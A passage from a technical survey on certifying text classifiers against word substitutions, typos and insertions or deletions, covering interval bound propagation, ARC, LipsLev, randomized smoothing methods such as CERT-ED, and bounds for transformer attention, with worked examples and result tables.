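Jia and colleagues let the network learn such a change. They put a trainable affine layer and a ReLU directly after the embedding table and draw the boxes after this layer. The layer handles each word separately, so the verifier can run every option through it exactly. Ten words with five options each need only 50 evaluations. When they removed the layer, or drew the boxes before it, they couldn't train a convolutional network that was certified on more than 52.2% of their development reviews. A classifier that calls every review positive would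 do about as well, since it is perfectly robust and right about half the time.

After the input layer, IBP proceeds as it does for images. Jia and colleagues add interval rules for products and for the softmax function used in attention, so they can also verify LSTMs and a small attention model. The bounds on a product of two intervals are the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points.

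### A simplex for a few substitutions

The box allows every word to change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) instead allows at most B substitutions anywhere in the text. In the ten-word example, setting B to three reduces the number of allowed sentences from almost ten million to 8,441. A box around those 8,441 sentences would still include the sentences in which all ten words change.

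Their enclosure is a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. For B = 1, its corners are the original text and every text with one substitution. For larger B, the verifier moves each of the other corners B times as far from the original. If d₁, …, d_B are the changes that B single substitutions make to the vector x of the whole text, then

> x + d₁ + … + d_B = the average of x + B·d₁, …, x + B·d_B.

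The text with all B substitutions is thus an average of corners, so it lies inside the simplex. If there are fewer than B substitutions, the remaining terms in the average are the original text.

Stretching the corners also introduces impossible inputs. Suppose two words are each represented by one number, initially 0, and each can change to 1. For B = 1, the simplex is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which correctly excludes (1, 1). For B = 2, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle contains (1, 1), as it must, but also (2, 0), where the first word has moved twice as far as any real substitution would move it.

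Which enclosure is tighter depends on B. Suppose that changing one word of a ten-word sentence can raise a certain first-layer neuron by 0.5, changing another can raise it by 0.3, and changing any of the other eight can raise it by 0.1. These are the largest possible rises:

| Substitutions allowed | True maximum | Simplex | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | at least 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | at least 1.6 |

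The simplex multiplies the largest single effect by B, while the box adds the effects of all ten words. For a neuron like this, adding the B largest effects directly would give the true maximum with little extra computation. Huang and colleagues instead run each corner of the simplex through the first layer, take each neuron's lowest and highest values, and continue with ordinary intervals.

The same method covers misspellings if the network reads characters, each with its own embedding. Huang and colleagues allow each letter to change to one neighbouring key on an American keyboard. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters, so it has 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 versions with one, two or three typos. They tested every such version of every sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a test collection of short film-review sentences, where a single sentence has up to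 1,436,026 versions. On longer news texts they could enumerate only the versions with up to two typos.

Enumeration found errors that a standard attack, HotFlip, had missed. Misspelling "seen" as "sern" in the sentence above changed its classification from negative to positive.

### Training against the worst case

These enclosures prove very little about an ordinarily trained network. In some cases this is clearly because the bounds are loose. Huang and colleagues found by enumeration that one of their ordinary networks classifies 69.8% of all test sentences correctly under every choice of up to three synonyms, yet IBP fails to verify most of those sentences. They suspect that synonyms are often far apart in the embedding space, which makes the simplex large. When they switched to counter-fitted embeddings, IBP verified up to 33.2% more examples, with the largest gain for an ordinary network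 and one substitution.

Both papers therefore train the network so that its interval bounds become tight. For each training text, IBP gives a lower and an upper bound on every class score. The worst-case scores combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all the others. Training minimises

> (1 − κ)·ℓ(ordinary scores) + κ·ℓ(worst-case scores),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, and κ sets the balance. (Huang and colleagues write κ for the weight of the ordinary term, so the letters in the two papers are swapped.)

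Suppose the correct class scores 2 and the only other class scores 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31. If each score may vary by 1 in either direction, the correct class scores 1 and the other scores 2 in the worst case, for a loss of 1.31. If the network learns weights that reduce the variation to 0.25, the worst-case loss falls to 0.47 while the ordinary loss stays the same. The second term therefore favors narrow intervals even when the network's answers don't change.

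Starting with the full worst-case loss makes training harder. Huang and colleagues raise its weight gradually from 0 to 0.75. Jia and colleagues also raise the weight, and they start with shrunken boxes that grow to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced the certified share by 5 percentage points for their convolutional network. Each pass over the training data takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training. After training, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while a genetic attack, which recombines altered texts, took more than three hours on the same reviews.

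### Accuracy under attack and under proof

Jia and colleagues tested their networks on IMDB and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For SNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and only the second sentence may change. Percentages are out of all test inputs, so a misclassified text counts as a failure in every column.

| Task and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified share |
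|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, convolutional | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Reviews, convolutional | IBP | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Sentence pairs, bag of words | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Sentence pairs, bag of words | IBP | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true share of robust inputs lies between the last two columns. For the IBP-trained review classifier, these differ by less than one point, so neither a stronger attack nor a better verifier could change the result much. The ordinary review classifier is robust on at most 7.9% of reviews, however good the verifier. In one case, replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" changed its answer.

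A defence that takes less computation is to add randomly substituted copies of each review to the training data. This raised accuracy under attack to 35.2% on reviews, but IBP could certify only 0.3%, so most of the reviews that withstood the attack may still be vulnerable to other substitutions. After IBP training, LSTMs had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, lower than that of convolutional networks, probably because interval errors accumulate over the long sequence.

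IBP training lowers clean accuracy on reviews by 8 points. The IBP-trained network doesn't fit its training data well. It classifies 86% of it correctly, which is less than the ordinary network achieves on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Of the reviews it still gets wrong under attack, only 14% had a confidence above 70% before the attack, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

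Huang and colleagues' results include the exact robust share, found by enumeration. Again the base is all test inputs.

| Perturbation | Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Exact robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 typos, film sentences | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Up to 3 synonyms, film sentences | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
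| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Up to 2 typos, news | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Adversarial training adds attacked versions of the texts during training. For typos in film sentences, the resulting network does slightly better than the IBP-trained one against the HotFlip attack. But its exact robust share is 25.8%, lower than the IBP-trained network's, so relying on the attack alone would have led to the wrong choice.

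IBP training is much harder to justify for the three-synonym property, where it gains 1.9 points of exact robustness over adversarial training but loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy. These sentences have at most 5,136 synonym combinations, which leaves few for an attack to miss. IBP training is more useful when the perturbation set is large, as it is for typos and for long reviews in which every word may change.

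### Moving the synonyms closer together

Both papers start from fixed embeddings, although Jia and colleagues' extra layer can reshape them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the embedding table itself. For each word w, they minimise

> (spread of w's synonyms) − (average distance from w to some random words, counting each distance only up to α) + α.

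The spread is the sum, over all coordinates, of the largest difference between w and any synonym in that coordinate. Reducing the spread shrinks the box. If w is (1.0, 0.2) in the two-dimensional example, the largest difference is 0.2 in each coordinate, so the spread is 0.4.

The middle term uses random words to keep different meanings apart and to set a scale for the boxes. Halving every embedding and doubling the weights of the next layer leaves the network and its bounds unchanged, so a small box helps only if other words remain far away. The random words also work against the merging of "good" and "bad" through chains of synonyms. Clean accuracy falls if α is too small, and the boxes grow again if it is too large. Wang and colleagues use α = 10.

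These are their certified shares, again out of all test inputs, for a convolutional network with several filter sizes:

| Training | IMDB | Yelp reviews | Film sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| New embeddings, then one ordinary pass | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| New embeddings and IBP | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The embeddings alone provide most of the benefit of IBP training, though further ordinary training reduces the share of certified inputs. Combining the embeddings with IBP training works better on all three collections and takes half as many passes as IBP training alone. A certified review must also be classified correctly, so clean accuracy on IMDB is at least 84.78%. This is higher than the 81% of Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained network, which shows that certification did not require the earlier loss of accuracy.

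Wang and colleagues list 67.83% for the original IBP-trained network on IMDB, but Jia and colleagues reported 74.2%, so comparisons with the older numbers need some care. Different test samples could explain part of the gap. So could a different use of the language-model filter, because leaving it out makes the perturbation set larger. The table's comparison with IBP alone is safer because Wang and colleagues ran both methods themselves.

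In another experiment, the models were trained with only some of each word's synonyms and then verified against the full lists. With IBP alone, the share of inputs certified fell quickly as the training lists got shorter, but with the new embeddings and ordinary training, it stayed fairly stable. This matters because an attacker may use a different thesaurus from the defender's, though the proof still covers only the lists given to the verifier.

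### The maximal safe radius

Whoever runs the verification chooses the synonym list, and a proof for one list doesn't carry over to a longer one. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, don't fix a list beforehand. They select one or more positions in the text and look for the maximal safe radius, which is the largest distance the embeddings there can move in any direction without changing the class.

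Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they compute a lower and an upper bound instead. For the lower bound, they use linear relaxations, with POPQORN for LSTMs and a similar tool, CNN-Cert, for convolutional networks. For the upper bound, they search for substitutions that change the class, using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the branches that have reduced the network's confidence most so far. The search considers the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest replacements for a word and discards those that would be the wrong part of speech.

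When only one position may change, any word whose distance from the original is below the lower bound is proved to be a safe replacement, whether or not a thesaurus lists it. In one of their examples, "odd" can safely replace "strange", while "timeless" falls between the two bounds and is undecided. If the lower bound exceeds the diameter of the embedding space, any word in the vocabulary is safe at that position. They found such positions in some IMDB reviews, using a convolutional network with small embeddings trained for the task.

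The proved radius shrinks almost to zero as embeddings get larger. For single words in sentences about films, the average lower bound was 0.278 of the diameter with 5 numbers per word, 0.141 with 10, 0.023 with 25 and 0.002 with 100. Standard GloVe embeddings with 100 numbers also gave 0.002. A ball that small probably contains no word except the original. The drop may reflect looser bounds as well as more fragile networks, and La Malfa and colleagues' lower bounds alone don't show how much each contributes. The small embeddings that did well represent little beyond whether a word is positive or negative, which is enough to classify sentiment but little else.

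When the list of permitted words is known in advance, verifying a synonym box is more useful than verifying a ball. The box extends only toward the permitted words. The ball extends equally in every direction, so it must stop at the nearest point where the classification changes, even if no word lies there.

Researchers still certify balls of embeddings, and the radii are hard to interpret. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares the radii for a toy classifier of online comments with distances between words, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A radius of 0.001 reaches the closest synonym pairs, and 0.005 falls within the range of synonym distances. At the smaller radii, neither the ball nor the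 set of single-word substitutions contains the other, because the ball lets every position move at once while a substitution moves one position a long way.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The IBP results above come from small networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not extend to BERT, a large pretrained language model, because interval bounds for attention are loose. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) had already certified BERT using randomised smoothing, which needs no layer bounds. It adapted the method to text by replacing words with random synonyms instead of adding Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues list the smoothed classifier's certified share on IMDB as 69.20%, well below their own 84.78% with a much smaller network.

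More recent training methods limit how strongly the output can depend on the embeddings. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduces growth bound matrices, which contain an upper bound on the slope of each output with respect to each input number. Training makes these bounds small. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. If Mⱼ bounds the slope for input number j, Tⱼₖ bounds the curvature for the pair j and k, and δⱼ is the change to input j, their main result limits the change in an output to

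> Σⱼ Mⱼ·|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ·|δⱼ|·|δₖ|.

This is correct, but the first sum alone is enough. Mⱼ bounds the slope at every permitted input, including those on the line from the original to the altered one, so the change can't exceed the first sum. Adding the curvature term can only loosen the bound. The term would be useful if the first sum used the exact slopes at the original input, which are usually smaller than their worst-case bounds. The paper claims a tighter guarantee, but this formula doesn't give one. Penalizing curvature may still make networks more robust in practice.

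The reported percentages are not shares of inputs proved robust either. Bouri and colleagues describe 90.7% on questions from Yahoo Answers as certified robust accuracy, but they measured it by running an attack on 1,000 correctly classified questions and counting how often the classification stayed the same. The 84.3% that the 2025 paper calls certified on IMDB appears to have the same origin. In Bouri and colleagues' table, 84.3% is the accuracy of growth bound matrices under one attack. It is 16.7 points higher than the accuracy of an IBP-trained LSTM under that attack, and the 2025 paper claims the same lead over IBP.

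Even as attack results, the percentages need converting to shares of all questions. The network with 90.7% has a clean accuracy of only 63.3%, so it withstands the attack on about 57% of all questions. The same table gives 67.3% for the older method, growth bound matrices without the curvature penalty. Bouri and colleagues define every figure as a share of correctly classified inputs, but each competing method's figure is below its clean accuracy, as it would have to be if it were a share of all inputs. If the older method's 67.3% is a share of all inputs, it is higher than the new method's 57%.

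The slope bounds could still be used for verification. Combined over all layers and time steps, they could give a lower limit on the winning class's lead for every permitted substitution, and the share of texts with a positive limit would be certified. For LSTMs, Bouri and colleagues compute the curvature bound only for the last cell in each reading direction, so most of the work of combining the bounds remains. Until someone does it, neither method has a figure to compare with Wang and colleagues' 84.78%.

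*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses a limit on a network's sensitivity to certify it against character edits. Its training method, LipsLev, divides the output of each layer of a convolutional network by a bound on that layer's sensitivity. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* explains, a single character edit can then change the class scores only by a limited amount, so if the winning class leads by enough, a certain number of edits provably cannot change the prediction. These edits can include insertions and deletions, which synonym boxes and simplices don't cover.

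## Insertions, deletions and other edits that change a sentence's length

The synonym boxes of the previous section give each position in a text its own small box of word vectors. This works because a substitution leaves every other word in place. But deleting the first word of "watch this film tonight" shortens the input by one word and moves "this" to position 1, "film" to position 2 and "tonight" to position 3.

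A verifier could allow for deletions by filling the empty place at the end with a blank and enlarging the boxes. If any one word of "watch this film tonight" may be deleted, position 1 holds "watch" or "this", position 2 "this" or "film", position 3 "film" or "tonight", and position 4 "tonight" or the blank. These boxes allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, such as "this this tonight tonight", but only the original and its four shortened versions can actually occur. For a 200-word review, the boxes allow 2²⁰⁰ combinations for 201 real texts. The boxes are also large, because neighbouring words in a sentence are rarely as close in meaning as synonyms. Insertion is worse if any word may appear anywhere, because every box then has to contain the whole vocabulary, and the verifier would have to prove that all texts of that length receive the same class.

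### ARC's language of edits

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presented ARC, a verifier for LSTMs that handles such edits. The user describes the edits in a small language that *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) had introduced for training. Each transformation has a match function, which decides which fixed-length stretches of text the edit applies to, and a replace function, which lists the fixed-length strings that may replace them.

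| Transformation | Matches | Replacement | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a stop word | "the", "to", "of" and similar words | nothing | −1 |
| Duplicate a word | any word | the same word twice | +1 |
| Substitute a synonym | a word with listed synonyms | one of the synonyms | 0 |
| Swap neighbours | two adjacent words | the same words in reverse order | 0 |

The user also gives each transformation a budget, the maximum number of times it may apply. For example, {(delete, 2), (synonym, 2)} allows up to two deletions and two synonym substitutions in the same text. The edits apply simultaneously to non-overlapping parts of the original text, so one edit can't act on the output of another.

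### Sharing and joining states

An LSTM's state after reading some words depends only on those words. "Watch this film" and "watch this tonight" therefore produce the same state after "this", and the verifier needs to compute it only once. Finding all such shared beginnings without listing the sentences is difficult. ARC does this by grouping states according to how many words of the original sentence have been processed and which edits have been used so far.

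With one permitted deletion there are two groups. Let Nⱼ be the state after the first j original words with no deletion, and Dⱼ the set of states after the same j words with exactly one deleted. If wⱼ is word j, the rules are

> Nⱼ = LSTM(wⱼ, Nⱼ₋₁)
>
> Dⱼ = LSTM(wⱼ, Dⱼ₋₁) together with Nⱼ₋₁.

The second rule covers the two cases in which the deletion has been used. Either an earlier word was deleted and the network now processes wⱼ, or wⱼ is the deleted word and the state does not change.

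Dⱼ contains one state for each place where the deletion could have happened, so it grows as the LSTM processes the sentence. ARC prevents this by joining the states into the smallest interval that contains them all. It then runs the LSTM on that interval with IBP.

In a toy example of the process, the network's state is a single number that starts at 0. Each step halves the state and adds the embedding of the next word. The embeddings are 0.4 for "watch", 0 for "this", 0.2 for "film" and 0.6 for "tonight".

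| Original words processed | No deletion | One deletion | Joined interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | nothing read yet: 0 | [0, 0] |
| 2 | 0.20 | "this": 0; "watch": 0.40 | [0, 0.40] |
| 3 | 0.30 | "this film": 0.20; "watch film": 0.40; "watch this": 0.20 | [0.20, 0.40] |
| 4 | 0.75 | "this film tonight": 0.70; "watch film tonight": 0.80; "watch this tonight": 0.70; "watch this film": 0.30 | [0.30, 0.80] |

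At the end, ARC joins the groups, which gives [0.30, 0.80] here. If the classifier outputs "positive" whenever the final state is above 0.25, the verifier has proved that no single deletion changes the output. The interval also contains values such as 0.5, which no sentence produces. In a real LSTM, the state has many coordinates, and the box around several states also contains points that combine coordinates from different sentences.

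Running the five sentences separately takes 16 LSTM steps. Sharing states reduces this to 10, and joining them reduces it to 7, though a step on an interval takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. For 200 words, the three methods take 40,000, 20,100 and 399 steps. With larger budgets, ARC keeps one interval for each combination of edits used, for example nine when two transformations may each apply up to twice. This relies on the fixed lengths in the language, which mean that the edits used so far determine how long the edited text is. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, even when the number of edited texts is enormous.

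### What ARC proved

Zhang and colleagues used ARC's bounds in training, as in the IBP training described earlier, and then verified the resulting networks. Their main tests use SST2, the two-class version of the Stanford film-review sentences. For small budgets they could also run the network on every permitted text, which gives the exact share of inputs on which it is robust. They attacked the networks with HotFlip, and every percentage is a share of all test inputs.

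| Edits allowed | Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Exact robust share | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deletions, 2 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| | HotFlip | 84.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% | 4.3% |
| | ARC | 82.5% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 duplications, 2 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 64.0% | 55.1% | 0.5% |
| | HotFlip | 82.5% | 75.9% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| | ARC | 80.2% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
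| 2 deletions, 2 duplications | Ordinary | 84.6% | 73.7% | 65.2% | 1.2% |
| | HotFlip | 84.4% | 80.6% | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| | ARC | 82.6% | 78.6% | 74.6% | 69.4% |

HotFlip training appears most robust under the attack in all three settings, but exhaustive checking shows that ARC training is more robust in each, by 2.0 to 5.9 points. ARC training lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 to 2.3 points. For duplications and synonyms, testing with the attack overstates the robustness of the HotFlip-trained network by almost 14 points.

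The low certified shares for the other networks come mostly from loose bounds, since more than half of the test sentences are robust. The same happens on the longer IMDB reviews. With two synonym substitutions, a network trained with ASCC is robust on 80.8% of the reviews but ARC certifies none of them, while an ARC-trained network is robust on 78.2% and certified on 71.0%. POPQORN, which fits planes to the gates, does better than ARC on an ordinary LSTM. It proved 28% of 100 SST2 sentences robust to three synonym substitutions, compared with 5% for ARC. On an ARC-trained network, ARC proved 67% and POPQORN 22%, partly because POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN 12.7 minutes.

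The joins lose more precision as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues took the network trained for two duplications and two synonyms and verified it with budgets from one to five of each. The certified share fell from 63.7% to 41.7%. Exhaustive checking was feasible only up to three of each, where the exact share was 61.9% and the certified share 49.5%. That gap of 12.4 points compares with 3.6 at one of each. At five of each, a single sentence can have about 10¹⁰ versions, and ARC still verified the entire test set in a few minutes.

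ARC also works on bidirectional LSTMs, by applying the same method to the reversed text, and on Tree-LSTMs, which combine words along a parse tree. Its bounds are much looser for Tree-LSTMs. On a five-class task with deletions and duplications, the exact share of robust examples was 40.0%, but ARC certified only 19.2%.

### Why the method needs recurrence

Everything above relies on the LSTM compressing the words read so far into a state that later words can't change. In a transformer such as BERT, attention lets every word affect the vector of every other word. Deleting the last word can therefore change the vector of the first, so the verifier can't reuse its calculations for the shared beginning of two sentences without modifying them.

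Some transformers let each word attend only to earlier words, so sentences with the same beginning have the same vectors for it. But the network has to keep all of these vectors because later words attend to them. Joining two edited beginnings therefore means joining their lists of vectors position by position, which again puts "watch" and "this" in one box.

An LSTM with attention on top is easier to verify. Zhang and colleagues extend ARC to such networks by computing an interval for the LSTM's state at every time step instead of only the last. These intervals must also cover states in the middle of an edit, because the attention layer uses them too. If "to the" becomes "the to", for example, one such state occurs when the network has read "the" but not yet "to".

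### Deletions that should not raise confidence

Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, studied a network with attention but no recurrence that classifies how two sentences relate, as in the SNLI task described earlier. They verified that deleting any words from the first sentence never raises the network's confidence in its original answer. This differs from local robustness, because the answer may still change. The property addresses the concern that networks ignore most of the text. For a fifth of the SNLI test pairs, one can delete at least 78% of the first sentence without lowering the network's confidence.

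The network, the decomposable attention model, transforms each word separately and ignores word order, so deleting a word changes only the attention weights, which must still add up to 1. If a word attends to three others with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third is deleted, the first two weights become 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The verifier computes the exact result of deleting each word on its own, takes the lowest and highest value of each number in these results, and uses the same bounds for deletions of several words. IBP then computes bounds for the remaining layers.

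By training against these bounds, Welbl and colleagues proved the property for 18.36% of all SNLI test pairs, compared with 2.83% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 77.22% to 75.51%. On MNLI, a similar collection, they proved it for 17.44% of pairs, but accuracy fell from 60.00% to 44.95%. Better bounds would prove the property for few additional pairs on the IBP-trained networks, because a search found violations for all but 19.26% of SNLI pairs and 19.07% of MNLI pairs.

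Exhaustive search could check nearly every case in which the first sentence had up to 12 tokens. In these cases, a network trained on violations found by search satisfied the property 31.90% of the time, compared with 20.68% for the IBP-trained network, but IBP could prove the property for the search-trained network in only 5.13%. Training for provability therefore produced the network that satisfied the property less often, the opposite of ARC's result. The property is also debatable, because a network may be right to become more confident when "somewhat" is deleted.

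### Bounding the effect of each edit

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. LipsLev, introduced in the previous section, relies on a bound G on how much one such edit can change the lead of class y over class k. For a network with one convolutional layer, *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* gives

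> G = ‖w_y − w_k‖ · (‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · M,

where w_y and w_k are the final weights for the two classes, Kᵢ holds the filter's weights for the i-th character in its window of q characters, and M is the largest length of any embedding or distance between two embeddings. If the lead is 5 and G is 2, two edits can't overturn it. The certificate is meant to be deterministic, and it takes one run of the network.

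The formula is correct for replacements, which change one character in each of q windows. It fails for insertions and deletions, as a small example worked by hand shows. Let "a" have the embedding 0 and "b" the embedding 1, and let a filter of length seven subtract the last character in its window from the first. The network pads both ends of the text with zeros, applies a ReLU to the filter's output for each window and adds up the results. For "abababababab" the total is 3. Inserting another "b" after the sixth letter raises it to 6. The formula allows a change of only 2 (taking the final weights to differ by 1), because it doesn't account for all the windows in which the characters after the insertion have moved by one place.

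A safe bound for one layer multiplies ‖K₁‖ by 1, ‖K₂‖ by 2 and so on, up to ‖K_q‖ by q. The paper uses filters of length ten on three of its four collections. For those filters, the safe bound makes G several times larger if the weights are evenly spread, and many certificates would be lost. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) repeats the original guarantee for all three kinds of edit.

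The paper's percentages therefore establish less than it claims, although they are consistent with all of its own checks. On AG-News, a collection of short news texts, the best LipsLev network classified 74.80% of the test texts correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% of all texts for one edit and 13.93% for two. Trying every possible one-edit change showed that the exact share for one edit was 62.07%, but this took 29 seconds per text, against about a hundredth of a second for LipsLev. There are too many possible two-edit changes to try them all. Forcing G to be small also lowers accuracy considerably. On film-review sentences, networks with ordinary training classified 86% to 89% of the validation data correctly, and the LipsLev networks 63% to 67%. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%.

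Extending the method to transformers would require a bound for the tokeniser, which groups characters before the network processes them, and another for attention, whose sensitivity has no finite limit over all inputs.

### Voting over edited copies

Randomised smoothing doesn't need such bounds, but it certifies the vote rather than the network itself. SAFER, the smoothing method from the previous section, covers only synonym substitutions. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ARC on IMDB, allowing two substitutions. For an ARC-trained network, SAFER certified 86.7% of all test reviews, at a 1% significance level, and ARC certified 79.6%. For a network trained on randomly edited reviews, SAFER certified 89.7% and ARC 0.1%.

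In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) extended smoothing to reordering, insertion and deletion, with a separate kind of noise for each. They tested LSTMs and BERT and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. Text-CRS pads every text to a fixed length n and treats deleting a word as replacing it with a blank and then moving the blank to the end. Its certificate limits the number of blanked words and the total distance that words move.

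In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) argue that this certificate cannot cover arbitrary deletions in texts of more than two words. Deleting the first of n words moves the other n − 1 words one place each and the resulting blank n − 1 places, for a total of 2(n − 1), but the certificate never allows more than n. The argument assumes that the text fills the whole fixed length. The certificate can still cover some deletions, because less movement is needed when the text fills less than half of that length or the deleted word is near the end.

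CERT-ED uses deletion itself as the noise. It deletes each word with probability p, independently of the others, and asks a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify what is left. Suppose an attacker has replaced r words. With probability pʳ, the noise deletes all r of them, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. No class can therefore gain or lose more than 1 − pʳ of the vote. The winner keeps its place if its lead exceeds 2(1 − pʳ), which gives the certified number of edits

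> r = log(1 − lead/2) / log p, rounded down.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same number of edits is certified for any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements of whole words. With p = 0.9 and a lead of 0.9, that number is 5. Even with a unanimous vote, it is only 6, or 13 if p = 0.95. Huang and colleagues estimated the lead from 4,000 copies of each text, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

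| Collection | Average words | Share deleted | Accuracy without and with smoothing | Median certified edits | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84%, 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47%, 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02%, 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.16%, 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.22%, 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

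The medians for spam and LUN are as high as the deletion rate allows, so a better classifier would not raise them. Deleting 99% of the words raised the median for spam to 25 edits but lowered accuracy to 84.19%. Results are worse for film reviews, probably because a single word such as "not" can decide their sentiment.

A fixed deletion rate doesn't suit texts of different lengths. Deleting 90% of the words leaves about four of a typical AG-News text but 38 of a long article. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, and reports higher certified accuracy than CERT-ED, especially on longer texts.

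## Bounding attention in transformer text classifiers

SAFER and CERT-ED, the smoothing methods described above, certify a vote among a classifier's predictions on many altered copies of a text. The classifiers they use, BERT and RoBERTa, are transformers. To prove a property of a transformer itself without sampling, a verifier has to bound its attention layers.

### Self-attention

A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates all of them in a stack of layers. An attention layer first applies three affine maps to every token's vector. They give token i a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each with d entries. The layer then computes

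> sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d (score)
>
> aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ) (weight)
>
> zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·vⱼ (output)

The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ multiplies matching entries of the query and the key and adds the results. The second line, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. If a token's scores for three tokens are 1, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

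Most transformers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. The layer then adds the result to each token's old vector and passes every token separately through a small feed-forward network. Verifiers built for images can handle the affine maps, the additions and the ReLUs, but three other operations need new bounds.

The first is the product of two uncertain quantities. Queries and keys both depend on the perturbed text, and so do the weights and values multiplied in the last line. LSTM gates also compute such products, but attention computes far more of them. For a sentence of 30 tokens, one attention layer of width 512 computes about 920,000, compared with about 2,800 for a whole recording in PROVER's spoken-digit classifier.

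The second is softmax, which combines exponentials with a division and makes every weight depend on every score.

The third is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation:

> LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε₀) + b

Here g and b are learned, and ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is affine, but the division is harder to bound because the numerator and denominator depend on the same entries. Suppose a vector has two entries and the first exceeds the second by between 1 and 3. After the mean is subtracted, the first entry lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the standard deviation equals this entry. Ignoring ε₀, the quotient is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from ⅓ to 3. If the standard deviation can come close to zero, the range becomes very wide, as it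 does for the logarithm of a nearly silent band. Most of the experiments below avoid this division.

### Two planes above a product, two below

Take a single product q·k, where q lies between q⁻ and q⁺ and k lies between k⁻ and k⁺. Four planes enclose it:

> upper planes: k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺ and k⁻q + q⁺k − q⁺k⁻
>
> lower planes: k⁻q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁻ and k⁺q + q⁺k − q⁺k⁺

Each plane follows from multiplying two nonnegative quantities. For example, expanding (q − q⁻)(k⁺ − k) ≥ 0 gives the first upper plane.

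If q lies between −1 and 1 and k lies between 0 and 2, the upper planes are 2q − k + 2 and k, and the lower planes are −k and 2q + k − 2. The table compares the upper planes at three points.

| (q, k) | True product | 2q − k + 2 | k | Average of the two planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 2) | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

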